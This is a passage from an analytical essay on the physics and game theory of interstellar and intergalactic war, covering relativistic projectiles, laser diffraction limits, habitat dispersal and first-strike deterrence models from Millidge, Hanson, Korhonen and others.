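Interstellar dust helps the defender by damaging fast projectiles. A stationary grain strikes a projectile at the projectile's own speed, so the same energy formula applies. Hoang and colleagues modelled the damage at speeds from 5% to 50% of light speed. At 10% to 20%, they find that dust could erode up to 30% of a layer one centimetre thick by the time a probe reached Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light-years away. A single grain 15 micrometres across could destroy a one-gram probe at a fifth of light speed, but in their model grains that large are so rare that the probe would almost certainly never meet one.

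Sandberg, Armstrong's co-author on the scheme for settling distant galaxies, is less sure about large grains. He told 80,000 Hours that astronomers can see fine dust because it has so much surface area, but do not know how much gravel there is. He suggests that dust might set a practical speed limit, and that a civilization could respond by flying slower, adding shielding or sending spare craft.

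A heavy projectile survives dust far better than a probe that weighs a gram. A dust grain hits with 63 times as much energy at 90% of light speed as at 20%, and 295 times as much at 99%. If erosion rose in proportion, a journey of 10 light-years would wear away up to about 40 centimetres of the projectile at 90% and two metres at 99%. These figures extrapolate far beyond the speeds that Hoang and colleagues studied, and *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) warns that there is no theory of how grains hit solid targets at such speeds. If they are roughly right, a long, thin rod weighing a tonne or more could lose its front end and still arrive.

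For a projectile fired at a planet around another star, hitting the target may be harder than surviving the flight. From 10 light-years away, a projectile misses Earth if its course is off by more than one part in 15 billion. Earth also moves its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so a projectile that arrives four minutes early or late after an eleven-year flight can miss. Interstellar magnetic fields add to the error. *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017) describes how collisions leave a fast craft electrically charged, which allows these fields to bend its path.

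The projectile would therefore probably have to correct its course on the way, which requires sensors, motors and electronics. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022), in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*, explain that interstellar gas hits the front of a fast craft like a beam of charged particles and produces radiation inside its shield. A solid lump of metal would tolerate this but could not steer. A guided weapon needs protection for its electronics, and defenders could see its motors firing.

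### Planets, habitats and the value of distance

In the same interview, Sandberg argues that "distance actually makes you safer". A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the people there time to move. Wiblin, recalling Gwern's writing, raised the opposite argument that targets would be unlikely to see a fast enough object coming and would have little time to react. A weapon travelling near the speed of light would arrive at almost the same time as the light from its launch.

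Warning time grows with distance for any weapon slower than light, as Sandberg's argument requires, but the warning per light-year shrinks quickly as the weapon's speed increases. Each light-year gives nine years of warning against a projectile at 10% of light speed, one year at 50%, 41 days at 90% and less than four days at 99%. To get a full year's warning at 99%, the target must be 99 light-years away. A laser beam gives no warning from any distance. For a target that cannot move, Sandberg's argument therefore holds for slow weapons, but the objection to it is right about weapons close to light speed. At around 90%, the answer depends on whether the defenders were watching when the attacker fired.

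Astronomers can predict where Earth will be centuries from now, and Sandberg agrees that people who stay on a planet are very vulnerable. His case for defence relies on targets whose positions are harder to predict. A space habitat that has drifted 100 metres from its expected position might escape entirely, and he thinks a freely manoeuvring spacecraft is even harder to hit.

A moving target can evade a projectile without warning, because light lag keeps the attacker's information out of date. If the projectile crosses a distance d at speed v, the information used to aim it is d/c + d/v old when it arrives, where c is the speed of light. Unlike the warning time, this age never falls below 2d/c, however fast the weapon is. At 10 light-years, it is at least 20 years. If a habitat in open space at that distance changed its velocity by one metre a second right after the attacker's last view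 of it, it would be some 670,000 kilometres from its predicted position when a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed arrived, nearly twice the distance to the Moon.

The same delay limits the most powerful weapon Sandberg considers. He calculated that a civilization could boil away planets many light-years away by covering a Dyson swarm with lasers. The beam has to be narrow to do damage, so it would miss a ship whose position the attacker doesn't know. If the beam were spread over a whole planetary system, it would only look like a bright new star.

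An attacker could instead fire a broad salvo. Covering every place the habitat might have reached with one projectile per square kilometre would take about 1.4 trillion projectiles. If each weighed a tonne and moved at 90% of light speed, launching them all would use at least five days of the Sun's output. A Type II civilization could supply that much energy, so the habitat would not be impossible to hit. But the energy needed rises with the square of the habitat's change in velocity. A change of 100 metres a second would raise it to about 130 years of the Sun's output, though lighter projectiles would need less energy if they survived the dust.

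Habitats are also easier to destroy once something hits them. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that a large enough hole in a sealed colony would kill thousands, according to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, propose that a whole civilization could live aboard ships travelling near light speed, where time passes more slowly than on planets, so that its members could cross the galaxy within a lifetime. They acknowledge that the ships would be vulnerable to destruction. This is because, by the energy formula, any small object in a ship's path hits it as hard as a relativistic projectile of the same mass.

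The attacker must also know which targets exist. Korhonen calculates that even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would need at least 200 more years to arrive. Korhonen thinks humanity could have its first permanent settlements in space within 100 to 200 years, so by the time a strike aimed at today's Earth arrived, people could be living in places the attacker did not know about. Self-contained habitats in the outer solar system might survive an attack that ruined every city on Earth.

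## Physics of war between galaxies

An attacker's information about its target is decades old when the target is in a neighbouring star system, but millions of years old when it is in a neighbouring galaxy. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that this delay helps the defender. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy is home to a Type III civilization run by mature AI. The two sides have roughly equal resources and have already invented everything useful. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that there are no wormholes or time machines.

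Millidge asks how much a civilization with well-behaved AI should worry about hostile aliens or rogue AIs in other galaxies. He concludes that war at this scale favours the defender, because destroying a prepared defender would take far more energy than the defender needs to survive. He adds that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details.

### Three weapons

Lasers are the fastest weapon. A Type III civilization could turn much of each star's output into a beam and aim beams from all over its galaxy at one point. Millidge estimates their combined power at about 10³⁵ watts, the output of some 250 million Suns. Intergalactic space is nearly empty, so the beams lose almost no energy on the way, and the target gets no warning. But because of light lag, the attacker's aim is five million years out of date when the beams arrive. The attacker can predict how stars, planets and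 the target galaxy's central black hole will move over that time, but not the path of a habitat that changes course at random.

Millidge calculates that such a beam would vaporize Earth in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin repeats the claim as "a few microseconds". Their own figures give about 1,000 microseconds, because breaking up Earth takes about 10³² joules and the beam's power is 10³⁵ watts.

Relativistic projectiles carry sensors, so they can survey the enemy galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of flight and steer towards targets that a laser would miss. Millidge expects large ones to split into swarms near the end. They are slower than light, however, so defenders who see a launch at 90% of light speed have about 280,000 years to prepare. Defenders can stop a projectile without destroying it, by blinding it or pushing it off course with lasers.

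Deflecting a projectile takes much less energy than launching it. In the previous section's example, defenders one light-hour away had to give a projectile moving at 90% of light speed a sideways speed of 30 kilometres a second. Even if they pushed it only with light, which is very inefficient, the light hitting the projectile would need to carry only about 1/5,600 of the projectile's kinetic energy. The defenders would have to emit more than that, because much of the beam would miss.

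The energy and material needed for launch would not deter a Type III attacker, however. Millidge imagines trillions or quintillions of projectiles in flight at once. A quintillion one-tonne projectiles at 90% of light speed carry as much energy as a Type III civilization produces in about three seconds, and weigh about as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. A quintillion projectiles is four million for every star in the Milky Way. Millidge thinks the lasers around one star could deal with hundreds or thousands a second. At a thousand a second, four million would take 67 minutes. If they all arrived at once, the defenders would have to spot them at least ten light-hours away. The outcome depends on how well the defenders' sensors and lasers work under that load, which nobody can estimate today.

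Invasion ships have to stop when they arrive, which takes enormous amounts of fuel if they use rockets, as Armstrong and Sandberg's figures showed. The exhaust also points at the enemy, and Millidge expects the burn to be visible for thousands of years. The ships are more delicate than projectiles, and supplies would take millions of years to reach them. Millidge therefore thinks they would be useful only late in a war, against a badly damaged defender.

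Ships could brake without fuel, for example by using a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that slows a ship by dragging on the thin gas between the stars. This would not solve the problem of secrecy, since Millidge points out that the drag would produce heat and make the sail glow in every direction. His follow-up, *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), assumes probes of about 50 tonnes at 90% of light speed, and names shielding, sensing and braking as the likeliest points of failure. To allow for failures, he would send 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy even without an enemy. An invader would need extra probes to replace those the defenders shot down.

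### The size of the laser

Millidge says that an aperture (the mirror or array that a beam leaves from) thousands of kilometres across could focus a laser on a target a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. For visible or infrared light, this is wrong. Light is a wave, so every beam spreads, and it spreads more if the aperture is small. The radius of the central spot is

r = 1.22 λL / D,

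where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the diameter of the aperture. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, an aperture of 1,000 km and a distance of 2.4 × 10²² metres (2.5 million light-years),

r = 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.4 × 10²² / 10⁶ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ metres.

This is 29 million kilometres, or about 0.2 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. A spot the size of Earth would need an aperture of 4.5 million kilometres, about three times the width of the Sun. A spot with a radius of 300 kilometres would need an aperture of nearly 100 million kilometres, about 0.65 times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

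This agrees with Millidge's estimate that a telescope array would have to be about 100 astronomical units wide to make out a one-kilometre region in Andromeda. The same optics apply to a laser, so a spot a few hundred times wider needs an aperture a few hundred times smaller, which is still a sizeable fraction of an astronomical unit.

A telescope that wide can consist of small mirrors with mostly empty space between them, because astronomers can combine the light and wait until they have collected enough. A laser array cannot use the same trick. Suppose scattered lasers, all perfectly in step, emit a total power P from mirrors with a total area A. The intensity at the centre of the target is about

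I = PA / (λ²L²).

The formula includes the total area of the mirrors but not the distance between them. Moving the mirrors apart makes the central spot narrower but no brighter, so the spot receives less of the power. Its share is roughly the fraction of the array's area that the mirrors fill, an effect engineers call the thinned-array curse. For example, a million mirrors, each 1,000 km across, would fill about 1/9,000 of a disc 0.65 astronomical units wide, so only about 1/9,000 of the power would reach the 300-kilometre spot. Most of the rest would fall across the 29-million-kilometre circle that a single mirror would light up.

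The attacker would therefore have to fill the whole disc. Mercury contains enough material to cover it with about 45 kilograms per square metre, so this may be possible for a civilization that can take planets apart. But the parts would have to stay in step to within a fraction of a wavelength, across a distance that light takes more than five minutes to cross. Lasers around different stars would not have to be in step with each other, since their beams would only need to overlap, but each would need its own full-sized aperture. A shorter wavelength would allow a smaller aperture. With one-nanometre X-rays, a 300-kilometre spot would need an aperture of about 100,000 km, but the optics would have to be a thousand times more precise.

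This correction mostly makes the weapon larger and harder to build, but planets remain in danger. If one star's laser could put its full output on an Earth-sized spot, it could break up the planet within about a week and would kill everything on the surface long before that. An anonymous web page, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes the same objection but overstates it, saying the weapon needs an aperture of 100 to 1,000 astronomical units. That is at least 150 times what the page's own formula gives for a 300-kilometre spot.

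A jet from a galaxy's central black hole would make a poor weapon against another galaxy. Some of these black holes eject narrow jets of matter, and the one in the galaxy M87 stays narrow for about 5,000 light-years. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a blog essay, calculates that a jet one degree wide, aimed from Andromeda at the Milky Way, would be about 44,000 light-years across when it arrived and less than a ten-millionth as intense as sunlight on Earth. Turning the jet would also take millions of years.

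### The attack and the defence

The attacker in Millidge's scenario spends millions of years mapping the enemy galaxy, then fires lasers and projectiles timed to arrive together. The lasers destroy everything whose position the attacker can predict, and the projectiles chase everything else. The attacker sees the effect of its first beams only five million years after firing them, so until then it has to keep firing without knowing what it has hit. Once the defences are weak enough, it sends self-replicating probes to hide in the ruins, multiply and attack from inside, where light lag is much shorter.

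Projectiles travelling at 90% of light speed have to leave about 280,000 years before the lasers to arrive at the same time. If the defenders see the launch, the attacker loses the element of surprise for both weapons. Millidge thinks the glare of a galaxy's industry could partly hide the launches, but that the projectiles would be conspicuous in empty intergalactic space.

His defenders prepare long before any attack:

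- They take hydrogen out of their stars and use it to fuel billions of habitats on random, shifting courses.
- They treat anything that cannot move as expendable, and keep cold, hidden reserves of industry and copies of their minds.
- They place sensors and lasers throughout the galaxy and far outside it, and spread dust along likely approaches to damage projectiles and make them visible.
- They keep enough weapons for a second strike, and enough forces at home to destroy any probe that gets through.

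Millidge compares an attack on such a civilization to "trying to punch holes in a fog". The attacker could widen the laser beam to cover everywhere a habitat might be, but Wiblin says the beam would then quickly become too weak to do serious damage. Whether he is right depends on how much the habitat changes its velocity. The table gives the strength of a beam wide enough to cover every place a habitat in open space could have reached if it changed course right after the attacker last saw it.

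| Habitat's change in velocity | Beam from Andromeda, 10³⁵ watts (multiples of sunlight at Earth) | Beam from 10 light-years away, one Sun's output (multiples of sunlight at Earth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre a second | 940 | 220,000 |
| 10 metres a second | 9 | 2,200 |
| 100 metres a second | 0.09 | 22 |
| 1 kilometre a second | 0.0009 | 0.2 |

Randomly changing a habitat's velocity by one metre a second would not protect it from lasers, even those fired from another galaxy. With changes of 100 metres a second, the combined lasers of Andromeda would be weaker than sunlight when they reached the habitat, even if the attacker aimed all of them at it. Random movement is therefore an easy and effective defence against lasers over intergalactic distances. It does much less against projectiles that steer, so the defenders would still depend on their sensors and lasers to stop those.

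This defence slows thought, because a signal crosses a planet-sized computer in about 0.04 seconds but takes years to travel between stars. Millidge expects the most powerful minds to need dense computing centres, which are also the best targets. A civilization could not wait for a threat before scattering its centres, because lasers arrive without warning. If he is right, a cautious civilization has to accept less capable minds as long as it has neighbours it does not trust.

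Millidge also suggests that defenders could shelter behind a large black hole, which would swallow an incoming beam or bend it away from them. The anonymous critique correctly points out that black holes focus light. Light passing about five astronomical units from the Milky Way's central black hole, for example, would bend just enough to reach a habitat one light-day behind it. An attacker who knew about the shelter could aim a beam to pass the black hole at that distance.

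### When the attacker has the advantage

Millidge gives three exceptions to his conclusion. The first is young or careless civilizations, such as humanity, whose people and industry cluster around stars and planets. An attacker could destroy them with few resources. Wiblin thinks humanity could have backup settlements on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. He considers an attack before then very unlikely, partly because nobody has attacked Earth in the past billion years.

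Another exception is an attacker that wants to destroy its enemy for ideological reasons and does not care how many resources or lives it loses. Since neither side can easily hurt the other once both have dispersed, such an attacker could keep up a siege almost indefinitely. But the fighting would be visible across the universe, and other civilizations might intervene, though their help could take millions of years to arrive.

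Millidge also thinks that the defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars, where targeting information is only years or centuries old. The figures in the table support this. At 10 light-years, a single star's laser could still hit a habitat that changes its velocity by 100 metres a second with 22 times the intensity of sunlight. The habitat would have to change its velocity by nearly 500 metres a second to reduce this to the intensity of ordinary sunlight. A civil war within a galaxy would therefore be more dangerous than a war between galaxies.

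His assumption that the two sides are equally strong is harder to defend. The range of territory sizes in Hanson and colleagues' model implies that one expanding civilization could have 300 times the resources of its neighbour. Even single galaxies differ. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* compares the central black holes that Type III civilizations might use as power sources. Andromeda's is more than 20 times as massive as the Milky Way's, but the usable energy also depends on how fast a black hole spins and how much matter falls into it.

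If defence takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, an attacker with more than ten times the defender's resources can still win by wearing the defender down. Distance makes this harder, because reinforcements from galaxies 100 million light-years behind the front would take more than 100 million years to arrive. A large civilization could therefore never bring most of its resources to the front at once, and the outcome would depend on what each side has near the battlefield.

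*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* makes the best case against Millidge. It agrees that beams and projectiles cannot destroy a galaxy, but argues that self-replicating probes can, because they use the target's resources. If each probe builds ten copies in 5,000 years, a million probes become 10¹⁷ in 55,000 years, about 400,000 for every star in the Milky Way. The defenders must watch about 10¹⁶ cubic light-years around their galaxy, and the essay argues that missing a single probe would defeat them.

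That last step assumes that the probe can multiply undisturbed. In Millidge's scenario, the defenders already own the asteroids and planets it needs, and they monitor all unusual activity in the galaxy. A probe would need thousands of years of mining and construction before it was dangerous. It could succeed where bombardment had already destroyed the monitoring, and Millidge's attacker would send it at that point. The defence can therefore let some probes cross the border, as long as it finds every one that starts to grow.

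According to the essay, the probes themselves might also fail. With unprotected electronics, cosmic rays would flip every bit of a probe's memory several times during a 25-million-year flight to Andromeda, so the probe would have to repair its data constantly. Copying adds more errors. If each copy has a 99.9% chance of being exact, only about 37% of probes are still exact after 1,000 generations. Some faulty probes might lose their weapons but keep multiplying, and crowd out the probes that still fight.

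These conclusions assume known physics. An attacker with a wormhole, for example, could bring one end to the enemy galaxy and send its whole army through, removing the defender's advantage of distance. Millidge says the analysis cannot be relied on if anything like this is possible. He also leaves out espionage, diplomacy and propaganda, and covers hacking only in a footnote, where he guesses that cryptography will favour the defender.

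### A patchwork of galaxies

Wiblin concludes from Millidge's analysis that the universe will probably become a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first, because conquest would use more resources than it gained. Even a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would make more by using its own galaxy and leaving its neighbours alone. A civilization that objected to something its neighbour was doing could probably stop it using fewer resources through negotiation or trade than through war. Wiblin contrasts this with the dark forest hypothesis.

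If he is right, little of the universe's matter and energy will be wasted on war, and the settlement phase will decide almost permanently who controls it. Wiblin describes this phase as a land grab lasting a few million years, which is long enough to settle a galaxy and perhaps reach the nearest others. In Hanson and colleagues' model, which covers a larger scale, expanding civilizations would still be claiming new galaxies for hundreds of millions of years or more.

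Millidge expects short wars in galaxies that two civilizations reach at about the same time, before either can fortify them. These galaxies lie along the border, and there should be relatively few of them. If two frontiers approach each other at half the speed of light and fortifying a galaxy takes ten million years, the two sides would contest a band about five million light-years wide. That is about 1.5% of the territory of a civilization that holds a sphere one billion light-years across.

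### Wars at the border

Hanson is less confident that borders would stay where they formed. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), reprinted in *Our Future*, he agrees with Millidge that long-range beams work only against predictable targets and that civilizations would keep their valuable resources moving. He infers that whichever side has more military resources nearby would win each local fight. If members of a civilization cooperated better with each other than with outsiders, each side would expect trouble at the border and send resources there. Otherwise, the outer border would be no more dangerous than anywhere else.

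Those resources are hard to move. A small seed can travel at half the speed of light because it grows from local material at its destination, but an army cannot multiply on the way. Hanson guesses that moving large amounts of material faster than about 2% of light speed would consume an enormous amount of energy unless the receiving end could recover it. Even so, a civilization that taxed its interior heavily could slowly build up a much larger force than its neighbour. The weaker side might then flee or surrender without a fight, and the stronger side could keep advancing.

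On Olson's figures, a front moving at 2% of light speed can never advance more than about 330 million light-years in today's distances, because cosmic expansion slows its advance. That would cover most of the width of the smallest territories in Hanson and colleagues' model, but only about an eighth of the width of the largest. Hanson suggests that an attacker at this speed might take all of a neighbour's territory in the roughly 100 billion years before expansion cuts galaxy clusters off from each other, but he overlooks how much expansion slows the advance.

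Places where three civilizations meet would be less stable. Hanson points out that even if all three were equally strong, two could combine against the third and would partly surround it as they advanced. He expects this to encourage civilizations to appear similar to their neighbours to attract allies.

Readers of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, disagreed about how much the border matters. One compared a settled star system to a mouldy orange, which other moulds leave alone because the mould already there controls all the food, and expected stable frontiers with intense fighting only in systems where both sides had gained a foothold. Another replied that invaders near the border would have short supply lines, and that bombing the defenders' industry could make the two sides more equal. A third pointed out that the border would be so large that each part of it would go through first contact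 separately, before the civilization as a whole had time to agree on a plan.

Hanson's worst case requires five conditions at once: civilizations plan for the very long term, they can move military resources quickly and efficiently, defence has only a small advantage, governments are strong enough to tax their interiors to defend the border, and yet they are too weak to stop their people from fleeing or surrendering. Millidge rejects the condition about defence. But a young civilization would have to decide how much to spend on its border long before it knew anything about its neighbours. Hanson fears that many would prepare for the worst and spend much or even most of their resources on forces they never used.

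## Game theory of the first strike

A civilization could ruin an unprepared neighbour with a projectile moving near light speed. Game theory applies to the decision to launch one because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A first strike is an unprovoked attack meant to disarm the other side, and a second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive it.

### The dark forest argument

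The best-known argument for striking first comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). Liu compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who move silently because others may be near. In this comparison, a hunter who finds anyone else can only "open fire and eliminate them" (quoted in Naudé 2023, *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*).

The argument has four premises. *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest* (2016), a blog post on the novel, quotes a summary that gives the first two as axioms, and Naudé explains the other two.

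1. Every civilization's first aim is to survive.
2. Resources are finite, so civilizations may come to compete for them.
3. No civilization can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Technology can leap ahead, so a weak civilization may soon become a dangerous one.

Liu concludes that a civilization should hide, and should destroy any other that it finds. Suppose civilization A discovers civilization B. If A makes contact, B learns that A exists. Neither can be sure that the other is peaceful. Even if each guesses that the other means well, neither can be sure that the other believes the same about it. On Earth the two could talk until they were satisfied, but light lag stretches every exchange over years or centuries. If A ignores B because B is weak, B may overtake it, whereas a strike now would end the danger.

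The first two premises have some independent support. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that a civilization will need to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its ultimate goals are. This is weaker than saying that survival outranks everything else, since a civilization could accept some risk to pursue its other goals. Scarcity is a poor reason for a raid between stars. Korhonen points out that people who can live aboard starships for long voyages must already recycle almost everything they use, so they could meet their needs at home more easily and safely than by robbing an inhabited system.

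The premise about technology applies most strongly to the travellers that Reiss and Feng imagine living aboard ships near the speed of light. If a ship's clock runs a thousand times slower than a planet's, a society on the planet has a thousand years to develop weapons during each year on board. Reiss and Feng think this would push the travellers to hide, or to send probes that destroy possible rivals in advance.

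Naudé sets out the argument as two small games. In the first, Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and a hidden neighbour can then reply, stay silent or strike. Earth does best to stay silent. In the second, the neighbour has found Earth and must strike or wait. It does best to strike, since Earth may strike if it waits.

These answers depend on the payoffs. In the games, peaceful contact is worth zero to both sides, the same as never meeting, while destroying the other side has a positive value. A strike always works, and the attacker loses nothing by it. Naudé mentions that a strike might reveal the attacker's location, but he leaves that risk out of the games. A civilization that valued trade or knowledge, or that doubted its weapons, would face a different choice.

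### The Hobbesian trap

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that two civilizations could destroy each other even if neither wanted anything the other had. They start from a theory in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in context. Someone can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do as they talk. Two civilizations that only exchange signals cannot do this, so neither could understand the other's promise of peace. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that the two could fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which both sides prefer peace but attack because each fears that the other will.

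*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) compares this situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. In the version in INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z*, each hunter gets 5 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 4. Both outcomes in which the hunters choose alike are stable, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. Both do better if they hunt the stag together, but hunting it is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to join in. Hunting rabbits is therefore risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either.

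In the interstellar version, peace takes the place of the stag. Suppose a civilization values peace at 1 and its own destruction at 0. A successful first strike is worth v = 0.9, slightly less than peace, because it uses up resources and ends any hope of trade. The strike succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, retaliation destroys the attacker. If the chance of being attacked is p, then waiting is worth

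(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p,

and striking is worth

s × v + (1 − s) × 0 = sv.

Striking therefore pays if

p > 1 − sv.

If a strike has a 95% chance of success (s = 0.95), sv is 0.855, and the civilization should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 14.5%. If s = 0.5, sv is 0.45 and the threshold is 55%. Striking is risk-dominant when the threshold is below 50%, which here requires a chance of success above about 56%.

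The formula assumes that a successful strike prevents the feared attack, which is only partly true across interstellar distances. A projectile sent 10 light-years at 90% of light speed arrives about 11 years after launch, and it cannot stop weapons the other side launched in the meantime. If half the feared attacks would already be on their way when the strike landed, striking would be worth only sv(1 − p/2), and the threshold would rise to (1 − sv)/(1 − sv/2).

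| Chance that the strike succeeds | Striking pays if the chance of being attacked is above | The same, if half the attacks would already be on their way |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 18% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |

A first strike would never be worthwhile if any attack it was meant to prevent would already be on its way. Even a strike that is certain to succeed is worthwhile only when the risk of being attacked is above 10%.

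The danger can grow because each side has to consider the other's fear as well as its aims. Suppose civilizations differ in how much they value a successful strike, with v spread evenly from 0.7 to 1.1, and strikes succeed 95% of the time. About 12% of civilizations have a v above 1.05 and would rather strike than live in peace. The rest know this, so each sees at least a 12% chance that its neighbour will attack. That risk makes striking worthwhile for every civilization with a v above 0.93, which raises the share of attackers to 43%. A 43% chance of attack makes striking worthwhile for any civilization with a v above 0.6, so they all attack, including the 88% that would prefer peace.

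If strikes succeed only half the time, the same reasoning does not start, because even the most aggressive civilization values an attempted strike at only 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 and so prefers peace. The reliability of weapons therefore matters at least as much as the number of hostile civilizations.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis describe their game analysis as informal. Their premise about language is also less convincing for close neighbours, who could exchange about a dozen questions and answers per century at the distance of Proxima Centauri. If the neighbours also sent probes to each other, they could watch each other act as well as listen. But a fast probe looks like a weapon, so sending one to build trust could start a war.

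### Korhonen's deterrence model

Korhonen cites a similar Cold War argument for striking first. In 1954, he reports, a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. The group reasoned that any war with a non-zero probability must happen eventually, and that a later war would be more destructive. Korhonen calls this reasoning mathematically sound, but it holds only if the yearly risk does not shrink towards zero. If the chance of war were 1% in the first decade and halved in each decade after that, the total chance would never reach 2%.

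The plan's supporters lost the argument, partly because the United States could not be sure of destroying every Soviet weapon and did not want to lose even one city. Korhonen asks whether an interstellar attacker would face the same problem. He focuses mainly on civilizations that can build interstellar weapons but live in a single planetary system, because they have the most reason to be afraid. He counts a colony as such a civilization if it makes its own decisions, so his argument also covers war between branches of one species.

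He makes six assumptions, and also supposes that nothing travels faster than light:

1. Civilizations weigh risks and benefits, at least roughly.
2. A civilization that has no reason to fear retaliation has little reason to destroy others.
3. Technology has practical limits, so at some point civilizations can no longer make their habitats much less vulnerable.
4. No defence is certain to work every time.
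5. No attack is certain to achieve everything it aims for.
6. Civilizations may be unable to verify each other's peaceful intentions.

The second assumption answers the objection that an alien civilization would be too advanced for humans to deter. Korhonen compares the attacker's options as follows.

| | Victim can never be a threat | Victim can be a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | No gain in security | Victim may retaliate |
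| Do not attack | No gain in security, and the victim may cooperate | Victim may attack or cooperate |

Attacking a civilization that can never be a threat is pointless, and attacking one that can be a threat risks retaliation. Another argument is that a hostile civilization a billion years old could have placed automated weapons around most stars long ago, and would have had no reason to wait until humans developed technology.

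Retaliation might also be more credible between stars than it was on Earth. The victim has no reason to hold back against an attacker that tried to wipe it out, and the fallout would not reach its own planet. Because an attack takes decades or centuries to arrive, civilizations also do not need to keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, which lowers the risk of accidental war.

Korhonen then notes that the attacker has to find every habitat that could strike back, using information that may be centuries old by the time its weapons arrive. It might also misjudge the victim's strength. Korhonen imagines a 16th-century raider who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and concludes that he has nothing to fear in his war galleon. An advanced civilization might even fake the signals of a young one to lure out aggressors and destroy them.

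Survivors of a first strike could rebuild. Korhonen writes that 5,000 people could become seven billion in little more than 700 years if their numbers grew by 1% a year, but this would actually take about 1,400 years at that rate, or about 700 at 2%. Either period is short for an attacker that wants lasting safety. Korhonen grants that survivors might prefer to stay hidden, but the attacker could not count on this. The attacker could leave automated sentinels behind to hunt them, at considerable extra cost.

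Other civilizations might notice the attack and decide to destroy the attacker as a dangerous neighbour. Korhonen calls them Nth civilizations and thinks they would most likely be relatives of the victim or the attacker, such as colonies or an original home world. Their presence would make it hard for the attacker to find a safe distance from which to strike. If civilizations are far apart, the victim has time to spread out and arm itself before the weapons arrive. If they are close together, the victim has less time, but there are probably more witnesses.

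His model multiplies four probabilities: that the attacker has identified all the essential targets, that its weapons hit them hard enough, that this permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and that no Nth civilization is able and willing to intervene. The chance that someone attacks in return is

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no Nth civilization).

This gives 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185 if the attacker is 95% sure on each count, and 0.34 if it is 90% sure.

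Korhonen uses research on nuclear strategy to judge whether such risks would deter an attacker. One study treated the ability to destroy ten cities as an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities had about 24.5 million people, or 7.9% of the population. Other writers suggest that about a million deaths would be enough. Korhonen concludes that an expected loss of between 1% and 10% of everything a civilization has would probably deter it. He calls any interstellar attack "a hazardous gamble" because an attacker would have to be 97.4% sure on each of the four counts to cut the risk of punishment to 10%, and 99.7% sure to cut it to about 1%.

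The model leaves out the danger of waiting. In the threshold example, Korhonen's two cases correspond to s = 0.815 and s = 0.656, so a civilization should still strike if it puts the chance of being attacked above 27% in the first case or 41% in the second. Korhonen's risks of retaliation, 18.5% and 34%, would deter a civilization that feels fairly safe, but might not deter a frightened one. The Cold War does not settle this, because the risk was much higher: an American attack after 1949 would almost certainly have brought retaliation.

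Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the four kinds of failure are independent. An attacker that knows its victim well would probably avoid several of them together. If all the failures happened in the same cases, an attacker with a 95% chance of avoiding each kind would face a 5% risk instead of 18.5%. The model also assumes that every failure leads to a counter-attack, although survivors and witnesses might be too weak or too cautious to launch one.

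Korhonen acknowledges that aliens might consider it a sacred duty to destroy other species, or might have become invulnerable. He compares a hostile civilization near Earth to the United States between 1945 and the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949, because it could probably hit humanity very hard, but humanity gets closer every year to being able to hit back. He also warns that a human probe could start a war if it accidentally damaged a hidden civilization.

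### Gwern's case for pre-emption

In *Colder Wars*, Gwern uses the same history to argue that deterrence would fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are "nigh-guaranteed". He lists four features that made a nuclear first strike tempting:

- The attacker can strike from many places at once.
- Each attack is devastating.
- The victim has no effective defence.
- The victim gets too little warning to respond.

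Gwern thinks each of these is even more true in space, where attacks can come from any direction and large bodies carry far more energy than bombs.

He considers whether a second strike could restore the balance, and agrees that a civilization could prepare one. It could hide a fleet in deep space to listen for regular broadcasts from home and retaliate if they stop. It could also keep launching objects on courses that narrowly miss its rival, and redirect them if it were attacked.

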